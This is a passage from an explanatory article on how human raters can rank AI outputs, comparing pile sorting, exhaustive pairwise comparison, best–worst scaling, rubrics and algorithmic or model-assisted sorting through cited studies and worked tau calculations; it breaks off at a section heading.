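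The methods agreed less when ranking whole models. Every method put GPT-4 first, mainly because even its worst answer was sensible. Yes/no criteria and direct rating ranked all four models in the same order, but best–worst scaling had a tau of only 0.33 with each of those methods. Best–worst scaling and all pairs had no correlation. The paper says that Mistral came last under every method, but its appendix puts Mistral second under best–worst scaling. Four models form only six pairs, so one or two changes of place can change tau a lot.

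#### Did the rankings match an outside measure?

Popp and colleagues also checked the rankings against a similarity score, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference answer taken from the intranet passage. The table shows Kendall's tau for the eight texts.

| Method | Total score | Honesty | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.357 |
| Best–worst scaling | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.794 |
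| Yes/no criteria | 0.546 | 0.618 | 0.567 |
| Direct rating | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.445 |

All the correlations for total score and honesty were statistically significant in a one-sided test. For comprehensibility, only the correlations for best–worst scaling and yes/no criteria were significant.

These figures are weak evidence about which method is more accurate. The whole difference in total score between all pairs and direct rating comes from one pair, the string of letters and the repeated phrase, and how a method orders those two matters little when choosing between methods. The researchers also used the score to pick each model's worst answer, so any method that recognised those answers as bad would agree with the score to some extent. Similarity to a reference is also a doubtful measure of comprehensibility, since an answer can be clear or unclear whether or not it resembles the reference.

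#### What the raters said in interviews

Three of the five people who judged all the pairs found the task tedious or exhausting. Some skimmed because the texts kept repeating, which matches the assumption in the reading model above. Two said that similar writing styles made the decisions harder and slower.

The best–worst raters complained less about repetition and more about the difficulty of picking a best and a worst text. Popp and colleagues attribute these raters' lighter mental load to having two criteria instead of ten, so best–worst scaling itself may have had little to do with it. Two of the five people answering yes or no wanted options in between. Those using the five-point scale mostly liked it, but all five complained about having to scroll repeatedly because the text didn't stay in view while they answered. A companion study on interface design from the same group, by Mertsiotaki,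 Hofmann and colleagues, looked at problems of this kind.

Some difficulties were unrelated to the method. Nine of the 20 participants found it hard to say whether a text was honest, and many couldn't distinguish overlapping criteria such as readability and fluency. Participants in every condition therefore spent some of their time working out what the questions meant. With five interviews per method, the comments help explain the times but can't show how common each complaint would be among raters in general.

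### Timing piles against pairs

We have to look beyond AI outputs for a direct comparison of sorting and exhaustive pairs. In *Pair-wise comparisons versus planning game partitioning*, Karlsson, Thelin and colleagues (2007) had 15 PhD students and a professor rank mobile-phone features, such as text messaging and games. Half the participants ranked 8 features and the other half 16. Everyone used both methods, in varying order, and ranked the features once by value and once by price.

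For the sorting, they put cards into three piles (for value, these were "necessary", "adds to the value" and "unnecessary") and then ordered the cards within each pile. For the pairs, they worked through a printed list of every combination and marked which feature was more valuable or expensive, and by how much. These are the mean times for both rankings together:

| Features | Three piles, then ordered | All pairs |
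|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.1 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| 16 | 12.0 minutes | 26.7 minutes |

Sorting took 43% less time than pairwise comparison with 8 features and 55% less with 16. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four cases, but not when 8 features were ranked by price. Having to mark how much more valuable one feature was than the other probably slowed the pairwise judgements, so the gap might have been smaller if people had only had to choose between the two.

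Participants spent less time on each pair when there were more features to rank. Two rankings of 8 features took 56 pairwise judgements, at about 15 seconds each, while two rankings of 16 took 240, at less than 7 seconds each. If participants had kept to 15 seconds, the larger task would have taken an hour instead of 27 minutes. They may have become quicker with practice, remembered earlier decisions or hurried because the list was so long. Karlsson and colleagues found no significant difference in consistency between the two groups, but with only eight people in each, they could easily have missed one. Sorting also sped up, from about 30 seconds per card to 22.

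*Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), a study of crowd ratings that predates today's language models, similarly found that comparing every pair took the most time in total, although each comparison was quick.

The ratios from the phone study may not carry over to AI outputs, because the name of a phone feature takes only a second to read. Reading our eight answers would add ten minutes to either method. Added to the average time for one ranking of 8 features, that gives about 14 minutes for sorting and 17 for pairs, a much smaller relative difference. Rereading would widen the difference again, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

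Judging fewer pairs can also make pairwise comparison faster than sorting. In a second experiment by Karlsson and colleagues, comparing pairs with software that cut the number of comparisons to about twice the number of features was faster than sorting cards.

### When does algorithmic sorting save time?

Algorithmic sorting also reduces the number of pairs, but each pair may take longer. Suppose a sorting algorithm needs S pairs, and each takes r times as long as a pair in exhaustive comparison. Sorting then saves time if S × r is less than n(n−1)/2, or

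r < n(n−1) / (2S)

The value of S depends on the algorithm. Merge sort, a standard one, builds short sorted lists and repeatedly combines them by comparing the best remaining item in each. With eight answers, it first makes four sorted lists of two, which takes 4 comparisons. Combining these into two lists of four takes up to 3 comparisons each, and combining those into one list takes up to 7. The worst case is therefore 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 pairs. In general it is

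S = n × k − 2ᵏ + 1

where k is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded up to a whole number.

| Outputs | Merge sort, worst case | All pairs | Sorting saves time if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 17 | 28 | 1.65 |
| 16 | 49 | 120 | 2.45 |
| 18 | 59 | 153 | 2.59 |
| 19 | 64 | 171 | 2.67 |
| 30 | 119 | 435 | 3.66 |
| 50 | 237 | 1,225 | 5.17 |

*Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (Jang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports an r of 2.6 for one expert comparing brain scans. If we use that value as an illustration, merge sort's worst case takes less time than judging every pair once there are at least 19 items. With our eight answers, it would take 58% longer.

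The threshold of 19 items is approximate. Jang and colleagues' unrounded times give a ratio of 2.58, which lowers it to 18. Both thresholds assume merge sort's worst case. On average, merge sort needs about 46 pairs for 16 items in random order, so it already saves time with 16.

The bigger uncertainty is that r comes from brain scans and may not apply to text. The expert spent between one and three seconds on each pair, so an extra two seconds made a large difference. If each pair also needed a minute of reading under both methods, with the same two-second difference, r would fall to about 1.03 and merge sort would save time with four or more answers. But a rater who compares every pair sees each answer more often and may skim more, which would raise r again.

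## Is a ranking made by sorting as accurate as one made from all pairs?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether sorting AI outputs ranks them as accurately as comparing every pair. A direct test would have people sort a set of outputs into piles and also judge every pair in that set, then check both rankings against a reference ranking. For now, we have to rely on indirect evidence, which comes from working out how a mistake affects each kind of ranking and from studies that compared pairwise judgement with methods other than pile sorting.

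### The nearest study

Ou and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They had 360 people give feedback on either machine-written summaries of news articles or colour edits of photos, using one of six interfaces. Each combination of interface and task had 30 people. One interface showed two outputs and asked which was better, with ties allowed. Another, close to pile sorting, had people drag several outputs into boxes running from first choice downwards, also with ties allowed. A third used the same boxes but didn't allow ties.

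After each round, an optimisation program used the answers to adjust the summariser or photo editor, which then produced new outputs to judge. Participants could stop from the fifth round onwards if they were satisfied, and the task ended after 20 rounds. So nobody judged every pair in a fixed set, and the study had no reference ranking.

For the summaries, a round took longer with boxes than with pairs, but the time per summary didn't differ significantly. People declared more ties with boxes. When the boxes didn't allow ties, people ticked "I don't know" significantly more often, so a strict ranking may be partly guesswork.

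The only outside check was how closely the wording of the summaries matched a human-written summary. On four such scores, comparing pairs didn't differ significantly from sorting into another version of the boxes, labelled from "Terrible" to "Excellent". But none of these scores improved significantly as people gave more feedback, so they probably aren't much use for judging either method.

Ou and colleagues recommend the labelled boxes partly because of the optimiser's estimate of how much people liked the outputs. For photos, this estimate was higher with the labelled boxes than with pairs. For summaries, the paper's text reports the same result, but its table shows the opposite. The estimate depends on the optimiser as well as the rater, so it doesn't measure ranking accuracy.

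### What one mistake does to each ranking

Sorting our eight answers perfectly into four piles of two gives a tau of 0.857, and judging all 28 pairs correctly gives a tau of 1.

Suppose a sorter and a pairwise rater each make one mistake about F, the sixth-best answer. The sorter puts F in the top pile with A and B. F now ties with A and B and ranks above C, D and E, so tau falls from 0.857 to 0.607.

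The pairwise rater prefers F to A. A drops from seven wins to six, tying with B, and F rises from two wins to three, tying with E. These ties don't reverse any pairs in the final ranking, so tau falls only from 1 to 0.929. A stays above F because it still has six wins to F's three.

The table shows these and several other mistakes, which the rest of the discussion explains.

| What the rater does | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Tied pairs | Tau |
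|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four piles** | | | | |
| No mistakes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0.857 |
| Leaves E in the top pile | 21 | 2 | 5 | 0.679 |
| Puts F in the top pile | 20 | 3 | 5 | 0.607 |
| Puts F in the top pile, with exactly two answers per pile | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.571 |
| Puts H in the top pile | 18 | 5 | 5 | 0.464 |
| **All 28 pairs** | | | | |
| No mistakes | 28 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Prefers F to A | 26 | 0 | 2 | 0.929 |
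| Prefers E to C | 25 | 0 | 3 | 0.893 |
| Gets all seven neighbouring pairs wrong | 26 | 0 | 2 | 0.929 |
| Prefers F to A, B, C, D and E | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0.643 |

The main argument for judging every pair is that a single mistake can do less damage than it can in sorting. Each answer takes part in seven choices, so one wrong choice has little effect on its position and cannot take tau below 0.893. When sorting, one badly misplaced card can cut tau almost in half.

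But the pairwise rater also has more chances to make a mistake, with 28 choices against the sorter's eight placements. To avoid ties, this comparison assumes that the sorter puts the answers in a full order. Moving a random answer to a random wrong position reverses three pairs on average and lowers tau by 0.214. A random wrong choice between two answers lowers it by 0.079 on average. A sorting mistake therefore lowers tau 2.7 times as much, but the pairwise rater has 3.5 times as many chances to make a mistake.

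If both raters make mistakes on 5% of their decisions, the expected loss in tau is about 0.09 for sorting and 0.11 for pairs. Judging every pair is more accurate only if the error rate per choice is less than about three-quarters of the error rate per placement. That seems likely, since choosing between two answers is simpler than finding the right place among eight. However, a sorter's mistakes are probably smaller than random ones, and putting an answer one place too low reverses only one pair.

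### How piles go wrong

The boundaries between piles shift as the rater reads more answers. Someone who reads H, G and F first will think E is excellent and put it in the top pile. After reading A and B they should move E down, but if they forget, tau is 0.679. A rater who reads A first is less likely to make this mistake. The same person could therefore sort the same answers into different piles if they read them in a different order. Rechecking the finished piles should catch many of these errors, but it takes extra time.

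Some instructions fix the number of outputs in each pile, which can limit ties. A cautious rater who is free to choose might put A at the top, H at the bottom and the other six in the middle. That ranking would contain no mistakes, but its 15 ties would give it a tau of only 0.464.

When pile sizes are fixed, one mistake can also cause others. If F is put in a top pile that holds only two answers, B has to move down to the second pile and D to the third. Tau then falls to 0.571, compared with 0.607 when the piles can be any size. If A, B and C are equally good, one of them has to go in a lower pile because the top pile is full.

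Raters who can declare ties freely may declare too many. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, some annotators never declared a tie, while others did so in up to 25.7% of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. The paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. The lower agreement may also be partly because a tie can't match a consensus that puts one item above the other. These annotators were judging pairs, so we don't know whether people who sort items into large piles are similarly less accurate.

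### How pairs go wrong

Raters may favour the output on one side of the screen, especially when the choice is close. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators chose the item labelled A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, depending on the annotator. This could be position bias, or the items labelled A may have been better if the researchers didn't assign the labels at random.

Shuffling the sides turns such a bias into something like guessing on close calls, and the results from the other pairs then correct some of the errors. Suppose a rater guesses on all seven neighbouring pairs (A–B, B–C and so on) but gets every other pair right. Counting wins puts two neighbouring answers in the middle of the ranking, such as D and E, in the correct order 62.5% of the time, ties them 25% of the time and reverses them 12.5% of the time. Even a rater who got all seven neighbouring pairs wrong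 would produce a nearly correct ranking, in which A ties with B, G ties with H and everything else is in the right place.

Tired raters' mistakes do more harm if they all affect the same outputs. Suppose the pairs come in list order, with the first output compared to all the others, then the second, and so on. The last six pairs then compare only the last four outputs. A rater who stops paying attention then leaves the order of those four to chance. If the pairs come in random order, the careless choices are spread across the list, and better choices made earlier can correct some of them.

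The rater's standards may also change during the task. If a rater first rewarded accuracy and later decided that clarity mattered more, the win totals would mix the two standards. Pile sorting makes this easier to fix because the rater can apply the new standard to all eight answers in one pass, while a pairwise rater would have to revisit their earlier choices.

Repeated judgements can't correct a consistent bias. A rater who prefers F to A, B, C, D and E because F is long will make five wrong choices when comparing all pairs, and F will rank first. A sorter with the same bias would produce the same ranking with one wrong choice.

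### Does comparing outputs with each other help?

Pile sorting and pairwise comparison both let raters compare outputs with each other. Yang and colleagues studied how much this helps by testing pairwise comparison against rubric scoring.

The study used 30 legal tasks, 16 from transactional work and 14 from litigation. Former law-firm attorneys had written them to resemble real assignments. For each task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote work at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions varied six qualities together, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

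Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the differences in quality modest. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to pick the better of two outputs, it chose excellent work over good work 69% of the time, and good work over intermediate work 67% of the time. Some other ways of varying the quality gave agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers wanted to avoid making the comparisons trivial.

The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one from each level, and either judged all three pairs (exhaustive pairwise comparison) or scored each output with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task.

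| | All three pairs | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

In the second row, rubric accuracy is based on comparing the scores of two outputs, with a tie counted as half right. Pairwise comparison was clearly better on both measures of accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.494 to 1.021 for the correlation and 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points for individual judgements.

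The correlation of 0.908 is for a group of raters, though, and a single rater would do much worse. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of quality levels on each task. If each of them independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. One lawyer judging all three pairs, with the same chance on each, would get all three right about 30% of the time. A person ranking outputs without other raters can therefore expect accuracy closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

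Length explains a large part of the result. The better outputs were usually longer, so a lawyer who preferred long answers would often have matched the intended order. Yang and colleagues tested this with 300 further comparisons, regenerating the weaker output in each pair to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps an excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it.

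Removing that share would lower the 66.9% to about 56%, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The comparison isn't quite fair, because length may have raised the rubric scores too. Length can also be part of quality in legal work, where a careful answer has more exceptions to cover. Even so, the intended order is a less convincing reference ranking than it first appears, and the gap between the methods may reflect length as much as accuracy.

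The rubrics may also have been a poor match for these differences, and a different rubric might have done better. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, the scores were the same about three-quarters of the time. Leaving out the points deducted for faults made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

The time saved by comparing pairs instead of scoring with a rubric also depends on the number of outputs. At the median times, judging every pair among three outputs takes about 6 minutes, and rubric scoring takes about 14. With six outputs, both methods take about 29 minutes. With eight, judging every pair would take 54 minutes and rubric scoring 38.

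None of this shows that pairwise comparison is more accurate than pile sorting. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to compare two things than to score one, and that lawyers may recognise qualities that a rubric leaves out. Both explanations would also apply to pile sorting, because sorters compare outputs and can judge them as a whole. A preference for long answers would also affect pile sorting. But if pairwise comparison worked because the lawyers considered only two documents at a time, people sorting eight long documents might not do as well.

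### What translators gained from seeing two versions

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of seeing two outputs together from the effect of examining them closely. Professional translators judged machine translations of news from Chinese to English and from English to German under three conditions. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked its errors. In the second, they saw two side by side and marked the errors in both. In the third, they saw two side by side and only rated which was better, on a five-point scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. The same three people judged each translation in all three conditions.

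| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Choosing the better translation without marking errors saved a lot of time but hardly improved agreement between raters. Agreement improved most when English–German translators saw two versions side by side and marked the errors in them. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the basis for the decision clearer, while a rater who only chooses has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. In both side-by-side conditions, raters agreed most on the shortest passages.

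The translators also marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations together. When they saw them separately, they often marked an error in one and missed the same error in the other. For Chinese–English, they marked the same stretch of text in 27% of cases when they saw one translation at a time and in 68% when they saw both together. For English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

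Consistency rose by about 20 percentage points even between translations that the raters hadn't seen next to each other. Song and colleagues think the side-by-side comparisons may have sharpened the raters' standards for what counts as an error.

A rater who sorts outputs into piles could benefit in the same way, since an error in one answer can prompt them to look for it in the others. This only helps if they reread the other answers, which they may not do. We can't tell from the study which method ranks more accurately, because it had no correct order to compare with. It also covered only some of the possible pairs. The translators judged five of the 45 pairs among the ten Chinese–English systems, all between systems of similar quality.

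*Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) compared pairwise choices with labels decided by majority vote and found less bias and error with pairs. Labelling puts items in categories, as pile sorting does, but someone who labels an item doesn't have to compare it with the others or move it when a better one comes along. The result is therefore stronger evidence against judging items separately than against pile sorting.

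### Does judging the same item repeatedly help?

Comparing all pairs makes a rater judge every item several times. The best evidence on whether this repetition makes a ranking more stable comes from a survey about life values, such as benevolence, security and power. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, had 101 people drag ten values into order of importance, without ties. Another 100 people used best–worst scaling, picking the most and least important value on each of 11 screens of five or six values, for 22 choices in total. Each value appeared six times, and each pair appeared together three times. Both groups did their task twice in one session lasting only minutes.

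Each person's two rankings agreed with an average tau-b of 0.47 for dragging and 0.69 for best–worst scaling. Some participants saw the values described differently the second time, for example as "helpful, honest, forgiving" instead of "benevolence". Among those who saw the same descriptions both times, the averages were 0.55 and 0.82.

If each person had a fixed true order of values, an average of 0.55 means the rankings they made by dragging could match it with an average tau of at most 0.775. The rankings were least stable in the middle, where the value in sixth place changed in 81% of cases, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last.

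Tau-b gave best–worst scaling some advantage, because it tends to be higher for rankings with ties, and best–worst scaling gave the ten values only about seven different scores on average. Best–worst scaling also took longer, at 8.60 minutes for the whole survey compared with 4.60 for dragging.

In another experiment, 148 people used both methods. When the descriptions stayed the same, the two rankings agreed with a tau-b of 0.75, which is higher than the 0.55 between two rankings made by dragging. The two figures come from different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that both methods capture the same preferences and that a single ranking made by dragging contains more random error than one made by comparing pairs.

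This supports the idea that repeated judgements, which exhaustive comparison also uses, make a ranking more stable. But Liang and colleagues didn't test exhaustive comparison, and they measured reliability, not accuracy. Life values are also short phrases that people already have opinions about, so ranking them takes much less reading than ranking AI outputs.

The result for dragging doesn't directly apply to piles either. If someone puts the fourth, fifth and sixth items in the same pile both times, any change of mind about their order won't show. Sorting into piles might therefore look more repeatable than a full ranking without distinguishing the middle items any better. A rater who needs a reliable order in the middle would have to compare those items again.

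Pairwise comparison doesn't necessarily require judging every pair. Using both simulated and real data, Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of random comparisons needed to classify N items with a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N. The total number of pairs grows faster, so the share of pairs that someone has to judge shrinks as the number of items increases.

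## What happens when a sorting algorithm chooses the pairs?

Algorithmic sorting skips the pairs whose order follows from earlier judgements. This saves a lot of work, but it leaves fewer judgements to offset mistakes than exhaustive comparison does.

### Merge sort on the eight answers

Suppose our eight answers arrive in the order D, G, A, F, H, B, E, C, and the rater makes no mistakes. Merge sort then runs as follows:

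| Step | Pairs the rater judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make four lists of two | D–G, A–F, H–B, E–C | DG, AF, BH, CE |
| Merge DG with AF | D–A, D–F, G–F | ADFG |
| Merge BH with CE | B–C, H–C, H–E | BCEH |
| Merge ADFG with BCEH | A–B, D–B, D–C, D–E, F–E, F–H, G–H | ABCDEFGH |

In each merge, the better of the two top answers moves to the new list. When one list runs out, the rest of the other goes to the end of the new list without further judgements.

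The rater judges 17 pairs here, the worst case for merge sort, and the other 11 follow by transitivity. For example, the rater never compares A with E, but A beat B, B beat D and D beat E, so A must rank above E. The rater sees A only three times, versus seven in exhaustive comparison.

Eight answers have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. Each judgement has two possible outcomes, so 15 judgements can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 orders, and guaranteeing a full order takes at least 16. The merge insertion algorithm never needs more than 16. Merge sort needs between 12 and 17, depending on the starting order, and averages about 15.7.

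Every algorithm must include the seven pairs of neighbours, such as B and C, because no third answer lies between them from which to infer their order. Sorting therefore removes mostly easy pairs. Neighbours make up 7 of the 17 pairs judged here, compared with 7 of the full 28.

### What one wrong judgement does

If the rater misreads B and prefers H to it in the first step, the list becomes H, B instead of B, H. In the merge with C and E, both beat H, and B follows H without another comparison. The same thing happens in the last merge, so B finishes eighth instead of second after appearing in only one of the 15 pairs the rater judged.

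The table shows what other mistakes do to the same sort.

| Mistake | Final order | Reversed pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers E to D | ABCEDFGH | 1 | 0.929 |
| Prefers F to A | BCDEFAGH | 5 | 0.643 |
| Prefers H to B | ACDEFGHB | 6 | 0.571 |
| Prefers H to C | ABDFGHCE | 7 | 0.500 |
| Gets every neighbouring pair it meets wrong | ADCBEHGF | 6 | 0.571 |

If the rater compared all 28 pairs, any one of these mistakes would leave tau at 0.929. The worst single mistake is preferring H to C, because it also moves E down, even though the rater judged E correctly. E was below C in its list, so it had to stay below C.

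In this sort, a mistake on one of the 17 pairs reverses 2.5 pairs in the ranking on average and lowers tau by 0.18, compared with 0.08 in exhaustive comparison. Sorting requires fewer judgements, so the rater is likely to make fewer mistakes, but not few enough to offset the larger effect of each one. If 5% of judgements are wrong, the expected loss in tau is about 0.15 for the sort and 0.11 for exhaustive comparison.

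That calculation overstates how much mistakes harm sorting, because it assumes they are equally likely on every pair. Most mistakes occur between outputs that are hard to tell apart, and a single mistake between neighbours reverses just one pair in the final ranking with either method. The methods differ when the rater makes several such mistakes, as in the last row of the table. Exhaustive comparison largely corrects them through the other pairs, but in merge sort they can add up.

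The rater also gets no warning of a mistake, because every judgement in a finished merge sort agrees with the final order, so the results can't contain a circular triad. A quick check is to go through the finished list from bottom to top, comparing each answer with the one above and swapping them if the lower one is judged better. In the example where B came last, this would move B back up to second place with seven more judgements, for a total of 22. An answer placed too high would need a pass from the top instead.

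Other sorting algorithms fail in slightly different ways. One adds each new answer to a sorted list, often stored as a balanced tree, by comparing it with the middle answer, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. With eight answers, this also takes at most 17 judgements. Suppose B arrives last and the rater wrongly prefers E, the middle answer, to B. The rater then compares B only with answers below E, so B can't rise above fifth place.

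### What happened with brain scans

The best-known test of algorithmic sorting with people is the brain-scan study by Jang and colleagues. Two technicians, one with 8 years of neuroimaging experience and one with 1.5, ranked 50 scans by how badly the patient's movement had spoiled the image. They ranked them both by comparing every pair and by using TimSort, a refinement of merge sort that takes advantage of stretches already in order. With either method, they could answer "no difference".

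| | Algorithmic sorting | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged by each rater | 206 and 211 | 1,225 |
| Seconds per pair (more experienced rater) | 3.17 | 1.23 |
| Total minutes (more experienced rater) | 10.63 | 25.10 |
| Agreement between the raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.77 | 0.71 |

One rater also sorted sets of 30 and 70 scans. The smaller set took 105 judgements instead of the 435 needed to compare every pair (24%), and the larger took 310 instead of 2,415 (13%).

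Both counts for 50 scans are slightly below the theoretical minimum of 215 judgements. That minimum is the number needed to guarantee a full ranking from any starting order, and a single sort can need fewer. Answers of "no difference" may also have shortened the task, because TimSort leaves tied scans in their existing order.

#### Why did each pair take longer?

Jang and colleagues suggest that the raters hurried through the exhaustive comparisons because they knew how many there were. If so, the slower judgements in the sort may also have been more careful.

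But the sorted pairs were probably harder too. If we ignore ties, 50 scans have 49 neighbouring pairs, and a sort has to compare all of them. They would make up about 23% of the pairs in the sort, but only 4% of all 1,225 pairs. Raters also saw each scan 49 times in the exhaustive task, but only about eight times when sorting, so the exhaustive task gave them more chance to learn what each scan looked like. Comparing the times for pairs that appeared in both tasks would show how much of the difference came from harder pairs.

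Harder pairs would also take longer to judge when the items are AI text outputs, but the effect of hurrying depends on how long the list is. A rater with only 28 pairs to judge has less reason to rush.

#### Does better agreement mean a better ranking?

The intraclass correlation measures reliability, and the study had no reference ranking to check accuracy. The correlation is also based on only two people, so one unusual rater could have changed the result.

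The way the study treated ties may have favoured sorting. The raters saw the images in the same starting order where possible, and TimSort keeps tied images in that order. Two raters who both answered "no difference" would then agree on the order of the images without having chosen it. For exhaustive comparison, Jang and colleagues removed this advantage by shuffling the images 100 times before calculating the correlation, but they couldn't do the same for the sort. The difference between 0.77 and 0.71 may therefore be due more to ties than to the raters' judgement. The study still shows that sorting saved a lot of work without an obvious loss of agreement.

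### Letting a model settle the easy pairs

Later methods reduce the work further by using a model to decide some of the pairs. In *EZ-Sort*, Park, Chung and Jang (2025) begin with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. When sorting faces by age, for example, CLIP matches each photo to a description of an infant or an adult, then to descriptions of narrower age groups. The program then places the photos in three to five ordered groups and gives each photo a starting Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. Merge sort runs as usual, but a person judges only the pairs that the scores leave uncertain.

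| Photos | All pairs | Sorting without a model | EZ-Sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 126 | 89 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 240 | 142 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 582 | 467 |

These counts cover only the judgements left for people. The counts for 50 and 100 photos probably come from simulations, since the experts in the study ranked only 30 images per collection. The saving depends on the baseline. EZ-Sort needed 29% fewer judgements than sorting without a model for 30 photos, and 41% fewer for 50. Compared with the counts Jang and colleagues recorded for brain scans, the saving would be 15% for 30 photos and 32% for 50.

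The paper also gives the share of comparisons that went to a person, but those figures don't fit these counts. For 30 photos, the share is 23.1%. If 89 judgements were 23.1% of the total, the sort would have needed about 385 comparisons, but merge sort needs at most 119.

Three experts tested EZ-Sort on images of retinas, historical photographs and faces. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was higher than with ordinary algorithmic sorting for retinas (0.94 versus 0.89), lower for historical photographs (0.73 versus 0.78), and the same for faces (0.99). Here, too, agreement can overstate accuracy, because when CLIP orders the same easy pairs for all three experts, their rankings match on those pairs whether or not CLIP is right.

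The EZ-Sort paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the sorted faces and their true ages, but doesn't specify whether people or simulated raters made the judgements. A follow-up, *Dodgersort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2026), reports a Kendall's tau of 0.67 to 0.74 for EZ-Sort in simulations with 50 to 300 faces. These figures are lower, but the two statistics aren't directly comparable, and tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation.

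Dodgersort adds a small neural network that learns from the rater's choices, and combines several models' predictions to decide which pairs a person should judge. In the same simulations, its tau was 0.75 to 0.84, but it used 24 to 91 more human judgements than EZ-Sort. Five people also tested it on retinal images, historical photographs and pictures ranked by beauty. Agreement was slightly higher than with EZ-Sort for retinal images and beauty, and clearly higher for historical photographs (0.82 versus 0.73).

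The beauty ranking is closest to judging the quality of AI outputs, because it has no objective answer. Raters agreed slightly less on beauty when an ordinary sorting algorithm chose the pairs (intraclass correlation 0.60) than when they put each picture in a category (0.64).

Automation also reduces accuracy. When Park and colleagues removed the neural network from simulations with 200 images, tau rose by 0.17 to 0.24, but the simulated rater had to judge 251 to 411 more pairs. The network saved work partly by making errors that a person would have avoided.

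### Using a model to choose the questions

*Surprise-Guided MergeSort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2026) uses a model mainly to decide which pairs a person should judge. The model first scores every item, which gives merge sort a rough starting order. A person then judges 100 random pairs. If the model matches fewer than 70% of those judgements, the program switches from merge sort to choosing pairs with similar Elo scores.

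Otherwise, it gives each candidate pair a "surprise" score, which really measures how uncertain the result is:

S = 0.4 × model uncertainty + 0.3 × closeness in Elo score + 0.3 × disagreement among the model's votes

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. To reduce position bias, the model judges the pair in both orders, and the program averages the results. The votes come from repeated runs of the model, which simulate five different raters.

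Suppose the model scores answers C and D at 70 and 65 in both orders, their Elo scores are 40 points apart, and three of the five votes favour C. The three parts are 0.96, 0.89 and 0.97, and S is 0.94. For A and H, suppose the scores are 90 and 20, the Elo gap is 400 points, and all five votes favour A. The parts are 0.36, 0.18 and 0, and S is 0.20. The threshold is 0.55, so the person judges C against D, while the program may settle A against H itself. If the person has judgements left in that round, they get the next most uncertain pairs.

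Transitivity settles only some of the skipped pairs, though the paper describes them all as settled this way. When a person's judgements form a chain, the program infers the remaining pairs from it. But it settles uncertain pairs by using the Elo scores or by keeping the existing order, which came from the model. These are guesses, and the paper doesn't report how many were right.

The tests used a simulated rater instead of people. It judged each item by its true score on a 100-point scale plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The tests covered three collections of images ranked by quality and three of sentence pairs ranked by similarity in meaning. Each method had a budget of 600 simulated human judgements.

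| Collection | Surprise-Guided MergeSort | Random pairs with Elo scores | Pairs the program settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| KonIQ-10k (images) | 0.658 | 0.655 | 535 |
| LIVE Challenge (images) | 0.741 | 0.679 | 526 |
| TID2013 (images) | 0.655 | 0.623 | 0 |
| BIOSSES (text) | 0.814 | 0.762 | 345 |
| SICKR-STS (text) | 0.635 | 0.639 | 535 |
| STS-B (text) | 0.765 | 0.651 | 535 |

The first two columns of figures show Kendall's tau against the true scores. The new method averaged 0.711, compared with 0.668 for random pairs and 0.641 for always choosing pairs with similar Elo scores. Much of the advantage over random pairs comes from one collection, STS-B, and on two others the difference is tiny. Each figure comes from a single run, so another set of random choices could change the smaller gaps.

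For TID2013, the model failed the 70% check, so merge sort did not affect the result. For SICKR-STS, the model passed, but the method did no better than choosing pairs at random. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have agreed with the rater mainly on easy pairs, which a simple average wouldn't show.

For our eight answers, the 100 test judgements alone would take more work than judging all 28 pairs, so the method makes sense only for much larger sets. Another risk with AI outputs is that the model may share a bias with the models that wrote them. If it confidently rates long answers higher, pairs that differ in length will look easy and may never reach a person.

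### Coping with mistakes

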